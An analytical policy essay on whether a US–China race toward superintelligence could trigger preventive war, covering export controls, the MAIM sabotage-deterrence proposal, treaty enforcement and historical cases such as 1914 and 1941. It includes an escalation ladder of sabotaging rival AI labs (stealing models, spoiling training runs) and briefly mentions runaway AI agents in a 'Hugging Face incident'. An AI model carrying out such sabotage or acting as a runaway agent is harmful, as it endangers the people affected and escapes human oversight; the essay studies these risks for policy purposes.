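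Restraint works better if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. Together, these give a 10 percent chance that their state is destroyed this way. A promise that halved the last estimate would reduce the overall chance to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make attacking pointless. If they were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same promise would still leave a 20 percent chance, and Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would then be very difficult.

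A promise of restraint also protects only a rival's survival. The United States could keep that promise and still use superior AI to get its way over Taiwan or trade, which is what a declining state fears in Fearon's older theory. Nuclear weapons are better at deterring attacks over these lesser disputes, because retaliation would harm an attacker far more than winning would benefit it. A state is most likely to risk nuclear retaliation when it fears for its survival, and restraint is meant to reduce that fear.

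To reassure its rivals, a leader could combine restraint with a slower pace. Patell and Guest point out that a promise need not last forever if rivals expect to catch up or to find another source of strength. Slowing down would shorten the time that rivals had to trust the leader, but the leader would give up part of its lead.

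## Does holding a rival back by denial or attack make war more likely?

A country that leads in AI and does not want to slow down can try to stay ahead by slowing its rival, and the rival can try to stop the leader. Either can refuse to sell the other what it needs, or sabotage or bomb its laboratories. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips.

In the bargaining models, slowing a rival's AI development shrinks a shift in power toward the rival but can enlarge a shift away from it. If Chinese AI were about to overtake American AI, a chip shortage in China would spare American leaders the fear of decline. If American AI is pulling ahead, the same shortage widens the gap that Chinese leaders fear.

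### The American chip rules

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, presumed that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review. At the end of May, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, under a requirement from 2023, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

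Chinese companies could still rent computing power in foreign data centres that others owned. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop them from getting around the controls this way. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

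Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The US Commerce Secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

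According to the text of the rule, the restrictions will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Yet the government that issued the rule now licenses some fairly good chips for export to China. Policy has changed direction twice in one year, so Chinese planners can hardly know how tight the controls will be in 2028.

### Could the controls lead to a war over Taiwan?

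A war would probably shut Taiwan's advanced chip factories, but China would lose less from this if American rules had already cut it off from the best chips. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are dividing. By Powell's formula, a shift of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is then enough to be dangerous. If chip supplies that China has already lost account for 4 of that 20 percent, war would destroy only 16 percent, and a shift of 19 percentage points is enough.

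A war over Taiwan would also hurt American AI companies badly, because they depend on the island's chip factories. China could therefore blockade Taiwan both to slow American AI and to pursue its claim to the island. The United States can weaken the first motive by making more chips at home, but if it no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it would have one less reason to defend the island.

Export controls might also cause a war by making Chinese leaders expect their country to decline. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade helps keep the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. The usual example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. But Japan could hope to seize oil fields and use them, while China could not count on capturing working chip factories, because they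 need foreign machines, materials and software.

The case for the controls is that they keep China from becoming strong enough to risk a war. With less computing power, Chinese forces would have weaker AI for hacking or planning an invasion, so Chinese leaders would be less likely to see a good moment to attack. American leaders would also have less reason to consider attacking Chinese data centres.

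Which effect is larger depends on how American labs use the time they gain. If the controls halve the pace of Chinese labs, American labs could halve their own pace without losing ground. Both countries would then approach superintelligence more slowly, even without a treaty. If American labs keep going at full speed, the controls make the gap grow faster, and Chinese leaders have more to fear each year.

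There is little evidence so far that the controls are pushing China towards war. The United States introduced the main ones in October 2022, and China has mostly responded with economic measures. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In October 2025, after the United States extended its restrictions again, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, which it agreed three weeks later to suspend as part of a truce. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite the new rule.

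China does not seem desperate for American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A government close to fighting over its chip supply would be unlikely to turn chips away, though it might do so to prepare for being cut off.

Chinese views of AI support the same conclusion. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports find no sign that Chinese experts expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. These findings are reassuring about the present, but they are weaker evidence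 of what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that the controls had made them lose the contest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or failed, because it would either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that foresaw this would not start.

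Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a lab's internal messages and break into its staff's phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or shut down a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb a data centre or its power plant |
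| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

They expect that states will rarely need to go beyond cyberattacks. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. A data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

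In their view MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but keeping it stable would take work. Each side would have to know the escalation ladder and believe that the other was ready to climb it. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would also keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

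If all this worked, each side would slow the other's AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage would push both sides to accept inspections, after which both could develop more capable AI without frightening each other.

### Would the threat keep the peace?

Nuclear deterrence threatens a state that attacks, which is usually easy to recognise, whereas MAIM threatens a state that does a certain kind of research. A lab can approach that research in small steps, by adding chips or automating more of its work, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. IAPS, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew that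 nobody would shoot. A state could also reveal its limits by starting low on the escalation ladder and leaving time to negotiate.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. Russian and NATO aircraft have had many encounters, and a mistake in any one of them is usually survivable. A state that waited slightly too long to stop a superintelligence might not get a second chance, so it would want to act early, when the evidence was still poor.

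That evidence might be very poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in the software of an iPhone or of Slack, the office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. The AI hacking abilities that AISI measured in 2026 make this more believable, although AI can also help labs find and fix such flaws. But a spy who reads a lab's messages may still not learn how close the lab is to superintelligence, since its own researchers disagree about that.

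MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave labs insecure. IAPS notes that someone who favours MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less of the labs' work and might have to use missiles instead of hackers. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

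A state could also spread its training across many sites. Mazarr already counts hundreds of AI targets in each country, which is why he doubts that either could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons. IAPS replies that AI computing is still highly concentrated, and that dispersing or burying it would take time, during which the rival could catch up. China might not need to destroy anything if it could persuade American officials that it had planted malicious code in their models, because they might then not dare to use those models for military work.

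Secret sabotage can fail as a deterrent, because a lab that blames its failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. Secrecy can help a state slow a rival down and avoid a diplomatic crisis, but a state that wants to send a warning has to let its rival know who was responsible. Conversely, if runaway American agents like those in the Hugging Face incident hit a Chinese lab, Beijing could easily mistake this for deliberate sabotage.

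Sabotage has sometimes not led to war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran did not respond with open force. But a state that considers sabotage easy and safe will use it on weaker suspicion, and so more often. Ten acts of sabotage that each carry a 2 percent risk of starting a war together carry a risk of about 18 percent.

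IAPS offers rough probabilities for the whole argument:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If that happens too, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

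Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as intended. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which makes a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as likely as success. Such a confrontation would not always become a war, since the United States might simply repair the damage and continue. Each government might also commit itself publicly beforehand, China to sabotage and the United States to retaliation, which would make it very hard to retreat.

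### Riding out the transition

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM. In his later essay, Mazarr repeats their warning that two states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on second-strike forces, which made striking first pointless, whereas under MAIM each side protects itself by striking first.

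Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and defending its data centres, strengthening its computer networks and preparing essential services to keep working during an attack. He admits that the promise alone would offer little reassurance, but a state that could survive a surprise would have less reason to attack out of fear.

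Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy rests on similar thinking. They model it on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, and they want the United States to be able to avoid disaster however AI develops. A government following it does not have to guess when AGI will arrive or decide when a foreign lab has gone too far.

Mazarr's version depends heavily on AI power growing gradually and unevenly. He expects a long series of smaller dangers, some from AI systems that cause unintended harm. The incidents of 2026 fit that forecast well, but the sudden acceleration that year fits it less well. If research by AI systems gave one country several years of progress in a few months, its rival might not be able to strengthen its defences in time. Slower development would therefore help a state withstand the transition, although neither RAND proposal calls for a slowdown.

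The two approaches also conflict on buried data centres, which are a sensible precaution under Mazarr's plan but look like preparation for a bid to dominate everyone else under MAIM. If Washington followed Mazarr's plan and Beijing followed MAIM, burying American data centres could provoke the attack it was supposed to discourage.

### When states have bombed nuclear programmes

Open attack has a longer record, though only against nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider it when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies differed widely and when the country seeking the bomb was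 highly autocratic.

All three conditions hold with the United States as the potential attacker and China as the target, since the two countries fought in Korea, but only two hold in the reverse case. If the pattern carried over to AI, American leaders would be the more likely attackers. However, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their results cannot show how much a nuclear arsenal would deter an attacker.

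In the best-known example, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but Israel faced few consequences in the short term.

The strike looks less successful when judged by its effect on Iraq's nuclear work. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs and that Iraq's leaders had not yet committed to a weapons programme. After the strike, Saddam Hussein gave the scientists far more money and staff to enrich uranium in secret. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the effort. Defenders of the strike reply that it removed one way of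 getting a bomb and that Saddam would probably have wanted one anyway. Even so, the raid led Iraq to hide its work. The inspectors' discoveries after 1991 probably also made American officials quicker to believe, wrongly, that Iraq had a hidden programme in 2003.

Iran had learned from Osirak and placed its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States joined in, using its heaviest conventional bombs. Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and then launched a smaller attack, clearly signalled beforehand, on an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

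An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had delayed its programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes damaged the buildings, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was.

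They did not settle the dispute either. Iran and the United States were in open conflict again in 2026, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres are already targets in war, though Iran was not trying to stop an AI project.

### Why China and the United States are different targets

The countries that attacked Iraq and Iran did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, and they could attack again if one raid was not enough. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation from the start, and each further attack would add to the risk. American officials once considered bombing China's nuclear sites, but that was before China had the bomb. Retaliation would not be automatic. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear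 weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting a war for its survival, and a government at peace would have much more to lose by taking such a risk.

A raid would also achieve less against AI than against a reactor. A finished model is a file that engineers can copy to another building or another country, so bombs would destroy computing power but not what a lab had learned. Copies of a model are also far easier to hide than uranium, which is itself hard to find after an attack. Replacing the chips would be harder for China than for the United States because of American export controls. An American attack might therefore delay China longer than a Chinese attack would delay the United States, which again makes the leader more tempted to strike.

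Some American analysts nevertheless want the government to prepare to block a Chinese AGI project. CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might do so. The CNAS analyst Jacob Stokes has written that in some circumstances Washington should consider strikes on data centres, possibly even before China has AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war. CNAS also suggests preparing to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. That is a much safer way to deal with falling behind, so having the option weakens the case for strikes.

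Planning an attack has its own dangers. An exercise could show American officials how badly an attack would go, but Chinese officials who heard about it might decide they had to hide or disperse their data centres. Washington would then be less able to tell whether China's AI development posed a threat.

### A treaty with force behind it

Some people who want an agreed slowdown think it would last only if backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called in TIME in 2023 for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. He thinks a superintelligence that nobody can control would almost certainly kill everyone, which he considers worse than even a terrible war. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium.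 They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on, and that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

A threat to enforce the treaty by force would be most believable against a small country. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a secret project in a third state, they could threaten that state together without much risk of fighting each other, unless it was an ally of one of them. Enforcing the treaty against either great power would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state and starting the war the treaty is meant to prevent.

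A treaty would still improve on MAIM in some ways. It could set a limit in advance, so leaders would not have to invent one during a crisis. Inspectors could supply better evidence than spies. A government that had signed would also know why one illegal data centre had been attacked, and might be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a general war.

But inspectors make mistakes, and when cheating is rare, many alarms are false. Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of breaking the treaty each year. Inspectors catch a real violation 90 percent of the time, but they also report a violation 5 percent of the time when the country is complying. Only 27 percent of their alarms are real, so a treaty that called for an attack after the first alarm would usually punish a country that had complied. If a second, independent inspection had to confirm the first, 87 percent of confirmed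 alarms would be real.

The time available for a second inspection depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks the limit needs to gain a dangerous lead. With a breakout time of two years, the other parties could inspect again, negotiate, impose sanctions and resume their own AI work before anyone considered force. If they had only two months, they might feel they had to attack on the first report. A limit set well below the dangerous level lengthens the breakout time, so it makes war less likely even if the treaty's final penalty is the same.

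For the United States and China, a threat to resume development is also more believable than a threat to bomb, because each would want to resume anyway if the other cheated. The threat deters less well if the cheater already has a long head start.

States might also enforce a treaty through the chips themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches and describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could halt a forbidden training run without firing a missile. But either could also shut down AI that the other's hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on. Unless the switch affected only the largest training runs, each government would have to worry that the other would use it at the start of a war.

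## What did great powers do when a rival was overtaking them before nuclear weapons?

A declining power that attacks another great power takes a far bigger risk than the countries that bombed Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites, which were much stronger than their targets. The clearest examples come from before 1945. Germany went to war in 1914 while its generals were warning that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when it expected the American fleet to be more than three times the size of its own within three years. Other declining powers gave way peacefully, as Britain did to the United States.

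### Germany in 1914

France and Russia had been allies since the 1890s, so Germany had to plan for a war against both. Its Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army against France first and left the east almost undefended. The plan could work only if Russia assembled its army slowly. Moran (2002) explains in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* that German planners were relying on Russian inefficiency for this delay.

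Germany's advantage over Russia in mobilisation speed was shrinking. In 1906 German intelligence thought Russia would need 30 days to mobilise. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev, 2014) reports that by 1913 the Russian general staff put the figure at 13 to 15 days, only slightly longer than Germany needed. By 1914 Russia had seven main railway lines to its western borders, and France was lending it money to build more. That summer Russia approved the "Great Programme", which would enlarge its peacetime army by nearly 40 percent by 1917. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online notes that the Russians had no desire to start a war themselves.

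Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had wanted to fight even earlier. On 8 December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his military leaders after learning that Britain would help France against a German attack. "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better," Moltke told them, according to an admiral's diary reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. Admiral Tirpitz preferred to wait a year and a half so the navy could prepare. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. The diarist thought the meeting achieved almost nothing because Moltke did not propose an ultimatum to Russia or France.

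Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could "still more or less pass the test" (quoted in Mental Floss). Jagow said he refused. Moltke expected that in two or three years Russia's railways would be good enough to defeat the German plan.

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany had restrained Austria, its only important ally, in earlier Balkan crises, but this time it promised support even if Russia defended Serbia. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) describes this as a calculated risk by the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann hoped that Austria would defeat Serbia in a local war. He was also willing to risk war with Russia and France, because he thought the crisis might break up their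 partnership with Britain. On 29 July Moltke urged him to mobilise, although this would probably bring France into the war (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

Early in 1918, after leaving office, Bethmann told a liberal politician that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. He also believed an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war. Bethmann had reason to shift some of the blame to the generals, but the diary from 1912 confirms that Moltke had been making their argument for years.

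German leaders knew that nobody was planning to attack them in 1914. Moran thinks they feared losing their freedom of action, because a stronger Russia would force them to replace their bold offensive plan with a more defensive one. This fits Fearon's theory that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept.

### How far historians accept the preventive motive

Fritz Fischer, a German historian, argued in 1961 that Germany had deliberately provoked the First World War to become a world power. Gerhard Ritter and Egmont Zechlin replied that it had fought to defend itself. Fischer's documents support the idea that German leaders feared Russia's growth, but he did not consider the war preventive, because he used that term only if the target really intended to attack within a few years. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, considers this definition self-serving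 because it helped Fischer present Germany's decision to fight as unprovoked aggression. Levy thinks the definition should depend only on the attacker's beliefs.

The political scientist Dale Copeland is the clearest defender of the view that Germany fought because it expected to decline. Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, applies a stricter test, under which the war was preventive only if fear of decline was the main cause and any others were clearly less important. He also considers another explanation based on Austria's quarrel with Serbia. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, the historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. If he is right, Germany's preventive motive does not show that it was mainly responsible for the war.

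Russia's growth cannot explain the war by itself. Moltke wanted to fight in 1912, before Russia had approved the Great Programme. Germany had a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was facing a revolution, and did not take it. Fear of decline probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they also needed a crisis that involved their ally.

German generals may have overestimated Russia, too. In the first battles in East Prussia in 1914, 16 German divisions beat 26 Russian ones, by Sergeev's count. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year the generals had feared, although three years of war had done much to cause the collapse.

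### Japan in 1941

Japanese leaders could see more precisely how quickly they would fall behind. In July 1940 the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70 percent, including 18 new aircraft carriers. The Japanese navy had long believed that it needed at least 70 percent of the American navy's strength for a good chance in a war, and many of its officers had resented the lower ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty. The navy expected to have about 70 percent in late 1941, but much less afterwards.

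The table shows the navy's forecast. The last column is a rough calculation based on a rule that naval planners knew at the time: a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of the number of its ships. If 100 American ships fought n equally good Japanese ships until no Japanese ships were left, √(100² − n²) American ships would survive.

| Year | Japanese strength as a share of American | American ships left out of 100 |
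|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 71 |
| 1942 | 65% | 76 |
| 1943 | 50% | 87 |
| 1944 | 30% | 95 |

Even at 70 percent, Japan would lose a simple battle of this kind. Its planners counted on surprise, better training and the chance to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. By 1944 they could hardly hope that these would be enough.

Oil was a more immediate problem. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and by August oil shipments had stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off supplies. Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it fought. In October Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told other leaders that the navy was using 400 tons an hour, or about 3.5 million tons a year.

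On 6 September 1941 Japan's government decided to prepare for war unless negotiations made progress by early October. It let that deadline pass, but in November it set another under a new prime minister, General Tojo. He pointed to the growing American fleet and warned that Japan would have no oil for its forces in two years and might become a third-class nation if it did nothing. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

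### Was it the coming shift or the embargo?

The timing suggests that the oil embargo, more than the American naval programme, led Japan to choose war. Japan had known about the naval programme for a year without choosing war. During that year it allied with Germany and Italy, expanded into Indochina and negotiated with Washington. Within about five weeks of losing its oil supply, it set a deadline for war.

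But the naval forecast made the embargo much more dangerous. If Japan had expected the ratio between the two fleets to stay the same, it could have made concessions to get oil and kept the option of fighting later. It might also have seized the Dutch oil fields and waited to see whether the United States would respond. The Japanese navy doubted the Americans would stay out, and knew it would be in a much worse position if they entered the war in 1943 or 1944.

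The embargo itself also shifted the balance of power, because Japan's warships could not fight without fuel. It turned a decline over several years into one that Japanese leaders could measure daily in tons of oil. They could probably have regained some oil by leaving Indochina and, as the United States later demanded, China, but they considered those terms worse than a war that many of them doubted they could win.

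Copeland also argues that Japan chose preventive war out of desperation, but he traces the decision further back, to the trade barriers of the 1930s, which made Japanese leaders expect to lose access to raw materials. Levy points out that American leaders may also have had a preventive motive, because they used economic pressure partly to stop Japan's expansion from weakening America's global position.

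The closest AI parallel would be a leader that denied its rival chips while its own labs advanced as fast as they could. But Japan's position was much worse than China's is now, because its whole military needed oil, while China can make some chips and buy others.

### What happens when researchers count the peaceful cases

Cases chosen because they ended in war cannot show how often power shifts lead to war, so Lee chose cases based on the power shift itself. He selected twelve pairs of great powers in which the weaker state's GDP changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger state's over about a decade. He also required that the declining state's military planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in a region.

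Ten of the twelve shifts led to war. The declining state started six of the wars and the rising state four:

| Declining state's war plan | Cases | It attacked | The rising state attacked | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A state that plans to win by manoeuvre hopes to paralyse its enemy quickly, often by cutting off its commanders from their troops. Every declining state with such a plan attacked. But war also followed in five of the seven cases with an attrition plan, so the results support only half of his argument. His theory correctly predicted seven of the twelve outcomes, compared with four for Copeland's theory and two for power transition theory. Chance alone would give about three correct predictions.

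The cases are also less independent than they look. Each of the ten cases of war comes from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 or one of the two world wars. All four attacks by rising states were German attacks on France and Britain. In 1914 Germany was rising relative to those two countries but declining relative to Russia, so Lee counts much the same decision both as an attack by a declining state and as attacks by a rising one. His rule about main enemies also leaves out shifts between countries that had little to fight about, so the share of all power shifts that led to war was probably much lower than ten in twelve.

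Kim and Morrow (1992) use a formal model and a statistical analysis to argue that nothing special happens when a rising state draws level with its rival. A predictable rise to 70 percent of the rival's strength should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as a rise to 100 or 130 percent. In their model, a rising state is generally more willing to fight if it accepts risk easily, dislikes the status quo and expects war to do it little harm. Their statistical results also show that researchers have to count allies when they measure a state's power.

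On one view, power transitions can cause huge wars only indirectly, because no state would start a war that it expected to be long and bloody. A shift in power may instead lead to a small war, which grows when other powers join it. This describes 1914 fairly well, since Austria's attack on Serbia brought in one power after another.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson tried to estimate how leaders expected power to change, not only how it had already changed. They used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's power in place of leaders' own, and found a link between a state's expected rise and attacks on it. This is better evidence than a list of famous wars, though leaders may have expected something quite different from what the model forecast.

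These studies make it hard to dismiss the danger of a coming power shift, but they do not give a reliable probability that one would lead to war, even for the period before nuclear weapons.

### Why Britain let the United States rise

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. Britain still had the world's strongest navy, but repeatedly gave way to the United States. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain eventually agreed to arbitration. In 1901 Britain accepted that the United States alone could build and control a canal through Central America. A few years later, it brought most of its warships home from American waters.

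British leaders understood that they were losing their lead over the United States. In 1902 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote privately that Britain could have kept American power manageable by intervening in the American Civil War forty years earlier. He did not expect Britain to get another such chance.

By then, war with the United States would have been a very poor choice for Britain. Britain could not easily defend Canada, and its navy could not defeat a country the size of a continent. Lee classifies Britain as having only a plan to wear the United States down through attrition. Germany was also a nearer threat, so Britain needed its ships in Europe. The United States mostly wanted influence in its own hemisphere, which Britain could concede without endangering itself.

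China and the United States have no comparable third rival to push them together, and Taiwan is harder for either to concede than a canal. A shared fear of AI that nobody can control might push them together as Britain's fear of Germany did in the earlier case, but only if both governments considered it more urgent than their fear of each other.

### What has to be added to decline

Levy knows of no war in which fear of decline was a sufficient cause. His *Preventive War* sets out what makes that fear more likely to lead to an attack.

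How leaders respond to a shift in power depends on its size and on whether they expect it to last. In the mid-1930s British leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary, so they tried to buy time. Leaders also pay attention to sudden shifts. In 1904 Japan attacked Russia partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway, once completed, would let Russia send much larger forces to East Asia.

The speed of a shift in power affects how long leaders have to respond, but it might also affect how large a shift they expect. Levy suggests that when leaders do not know how far a rival will rise, they may judge this by how quickly it is rising. Slowing AI could therefore calm a country that is falling behind, even if the final gap stayed the same, because its leaders might expect a smaller one.

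Declining states are more likely to attack if they expect their rival to exploit its new strength, perhaps because the two have an old territorial dispute. They also need a good chance of winning now with acceptable losses. For instance, Israel had a stronger motive to attack Egypt in 1956 because its leaders thought another war was inevitable and had at first failed to get enough arms from other countries.

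Who makes the decision can also matter. Moltke's uncle, who led the general staff before him, wanted to attack France in 1867 and Russia in 1887. Otto von Bismarck, who ran Prussian and later German policy, rejected his advice and compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. In 1914 Bethmann heard similar advice and accepted the risk of war.

A country that refuses to fight a preventive war may still end up at war later. Britain and France could probably have defeated Germany fairly easily in 1936, when it sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of its treaties. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders feared a war then would leave Europe less stable without making Britain safer. Three years later, Britain and France had to fight a far stronger Germany. Waiting had given them time to rearm, but this helped only partly because Germany was rearming too.

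### Do democracies behave differently?

Schweller argues that declining democracies choose responses other than preventive war, and in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* he makes the stronger claim that no democracy had ever started one. He thinks their choice of response depends partly on whether the rising state is also a democracy. Britain's response to the United States fits this pattern.

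Levy thinks Schweller's claim is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are less likely to fight preventive wars. Israel had a preventive motive in 1956 and when it bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, and American leaders used fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons to justify war in 1991 and 2003. Schweller's defenders could reply that these targets were much weaker than their attackers, so the examples count less against a narrower claim about wars between equals.

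Democratic leaders have some reason to wait, because a war now would hurt them politically, while they can leave the effects of decline to their successors. But Levy notes that people often take excessive risks to avoid losing what they already have. American voters and leaders might see falling from first place as such a loss.

Schweller and Lee disagree about what would happen if American power declined. Schweller's theory would predict that the United States would rearm or form alliances, while Lee predicted a more aggressive United States and a cautious China. If AI instead widened the American lead, China would be the declining state, and both theories would give reasons to worry about what it might do.

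### What carries over to AI

None of these states faced nuclear retaliation. German leaders in July 1914 could imagine winning a war with bearable losses, but the war killed ten million people and ended the German monarchy. In Powell's formula, the more destructive leaders expect a war to be, the larger the shift in power needed to make them fight. Nuclear weapons make it much harder for leaders to underestimate how destructive a war would be, so the record before 1945 almost certainly overstates how willing the United States or China would be to attack.

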